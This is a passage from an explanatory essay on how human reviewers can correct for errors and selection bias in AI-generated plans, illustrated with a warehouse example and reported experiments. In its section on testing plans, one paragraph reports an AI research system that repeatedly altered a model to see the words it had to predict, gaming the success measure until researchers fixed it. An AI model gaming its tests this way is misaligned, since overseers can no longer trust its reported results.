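Tao and colleagues tested another requirement, that people give written reasons for their decisions. In a university data science course, 129 students wrote short research proposals and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had it make four sound suggestions and four flawed ones, which cited an invented theory, recommended irrelevant data, misread possible results and proposed an unsuitable structure. All the students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes. Half only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the other half also had to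 explain each decision.

| | Decision only | Decision with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Writing reasons reduced acceptance of every type of flawed suggestion and did not significantly change acceptance of sound ones. That is better than general distrust, which would have reduced both. The difference in the last row could be due to chance.

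Many of the reasons were shallow, though. Students wrote things like "worth adding" or repeated the benefits the AI had claimed. Those who rejected the suggestion based on a misreading of the results usually identified the error, but many who rejected irrelevant data or an unsuitable structure said only that the change was unnecessary.

A reviewer may have sound reasons for approving a top-ranked plan even when its score is 40 too high, because a plan can rank first on an inflated score without having a visible flaw. Reviewers should therefore state on the form how much they expect the plan to save and why that figure differs from the score, rather than only that the plan seems sensible. The student experiment makes this worth trying, but it tested whether people catch flaws, not whether they correct numbers.

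### Keeping reviewers attentive

Every remedy so far depends on reviewers making an effort, and they may try less hard when they trust the AI. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from a survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

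Some recruiters worked alone, while others had an AI whose accuracy they knew. They practised on the first 12 applications. The table shows approximate results for the other 32, after adjusting for differences between recruiters.

| Help from AI | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75% | 30 seconds |
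| Better AI | 85% | 74% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 85% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those who worked alone, and those with the better AI spent no extra time. Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop paying attention. The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on time, since the difference between 75% and 74% is well within chance. On a ten-point measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, the group with the weaker AI did better, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

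The table also shows that recruiters gave the AI too little weight, even though they spent little time on the applications. Those with the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time if they had always followed it, about ten percentage points more often than they were. Those with the perfect AI had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, yet their accuracy shows that they overruled it about 15% of the time.

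Making the AI worse is therefore a poor way to keep reviewers attentive. In the warehouse, doubling the scorer's errors would reduce the average saving of the best of 20 plans from 140 to 125, and a more attentive reviewer would have to make up that loss before producing any net gain. It makes more sense for reviewers to focus on plans whose corrected estimates are close to the hurdle, because careful review is most likely to change those decisions.

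### Testing the plan

When judgement is unreliable, an organisation can test the plan. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this with AI research ideas, turning each idea into code, running the experiment and recording the result. A test in one of the paper's two tasks needs eight graphics processors for 25 minutes. In the earlier study by Si and colleagues, human experts spent an average of 103 hours on each idea.

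The other task was to improve a method for training a small model to solve mathematics problems. The existing method reached 48.0% accuracy. Three AI models from 2025 proposed 500 ideas each, using the results of earlier ideas to develop later ones. The average result was between 44% and 48%, depending on the model and the type of idea, so a typical idea was no improvement. But each model's best idea reached at least 60%, and the best overall reached 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem. Without the tests, a reviewer would have had to find these few ideas among hundreds of plausible ones.

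The best test result is also a score selected for being the highest. If repeated runs of one method differed by a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of 500 equally good ideas would look about 6 points better than it was. That much luck would explain only part of a 21-point gain, but 69.4% would still be too high a forecast. Si and colleagues also caution that the winning ideas may not work on other data or at a larger scale.

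Tests can also reward the wrong thing. While the researchers were developing the task of training a language model faster, the AI several times changed the model to give it access to the words it was supposed to predict. The researchers had to fix how they measured success to prevent this. A warehouse plan could similarly do well in a pilot by moving slow work into aisles that the pilot doesn't measure.

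A pilot of a warehouse plan costs far more than 25 minutes of computing, so the reviewer needs to know what it is worth. Without a pilot, the reviewer rejects any plan with a best estimate below 150. A pilot is useful only if it might change that decision. Its average value is

$$\tau\,[\phi(z) - z\,\Phi(-z)], \qquad \tau = \frac{v}{\sqrt{v + u}}, \qquad z = \frac{|\text{hurdle} - \text{best estimate}|}{\tau}$$

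Here *v* is the variance of the plan's true value around the best estimate, and *u* is the variance of the pilot's error. In the warehouse example, *v* is 450. τ measures how far the pilot is likely to move the estimate. As before, φ is the height of the bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point.

| AI's score | Best estimate | Value of a perfect pilot | Value if the pilot's error is 15 | Value if the pilot's error is 30 |
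|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 130 | $2,000 | $1,100 | $300 |
| 179 | 140 | $4,200 | $2,900 | $1,300 |
| 200 | 150 | $8,500 | $6,900 | $4,900 |

For the plan that scored 179, even a perfect pilot is worth only $4,200, so a $10,000 pilot in one aisle would cost more than it is worth. It could still be worthwhile if the company would use the plan in ten similar warehouses, because the result would then be worth about ten times as much.

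A fresh re-scoring with an error of 30 is worth the same $1,300 as a pilot with that error and may cost much less. The new score would have to be at least 171 to raise the best estimate to 150, which would happen about one time in five.

Before a pilot begins, the reviewer should decide what result would lead to approval. A manager who repeats a pilot until it succeeds, or pilots five plans and accepts the best result without discounting it, reintroduces the selection problem.

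### A procedure for the warehouse reviewer

The table applies these steps to the best of 20 plans, with a score of 179.

| Step | In the warehouse | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the saving before seeing the score | 120 | Experiments in which delaying AI advice made people more critical, though not with top-ranked plans |
| Ask how many plans the AI scored | 20, each scored once | Statistics, and experiments in which reminders of missing cases reduced selection neglect |
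| Obtain all the scores | Standard deviation of about 42, with no extreme scores | Statistics only; showing people alternatives has had mixed results |
| Estimate the reliability | Variance of 1,800, of which past outcomes suggest 900 is error, so 0.5 | Statistics only |
| Shrink the score | 100 + 0.5 × 79, or about 140 | Statistics, and trials on language models |
| Compare with the hurdle | 140 is below 150, so reject unless new evidence changes the estimate | Statistics only |
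| Consider re-scoring or a pilot | Worth at most $4,200 | Statistics, and experiments in which a second person's forecast reduced overestimates |

The reviewer only needs to be confident that the reliability is below 0.63, the level at which a score of 179 would clear the hurdle. If the records are too sparse to tell, collecting outcomes from past plans may be a better use of money than piloting this one, because those outcomes will help with every later decision.

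The reviewer should also take into account their own estimate of 120. If its errors have a standard deviation of 60, including it lowers the best estimate to 137 and the most a pilot could be worth to $3,200. If the reviewer's estimate is low because of a specific cost that the AI missed, the reviewer should instead subtract the full cost from the 140.
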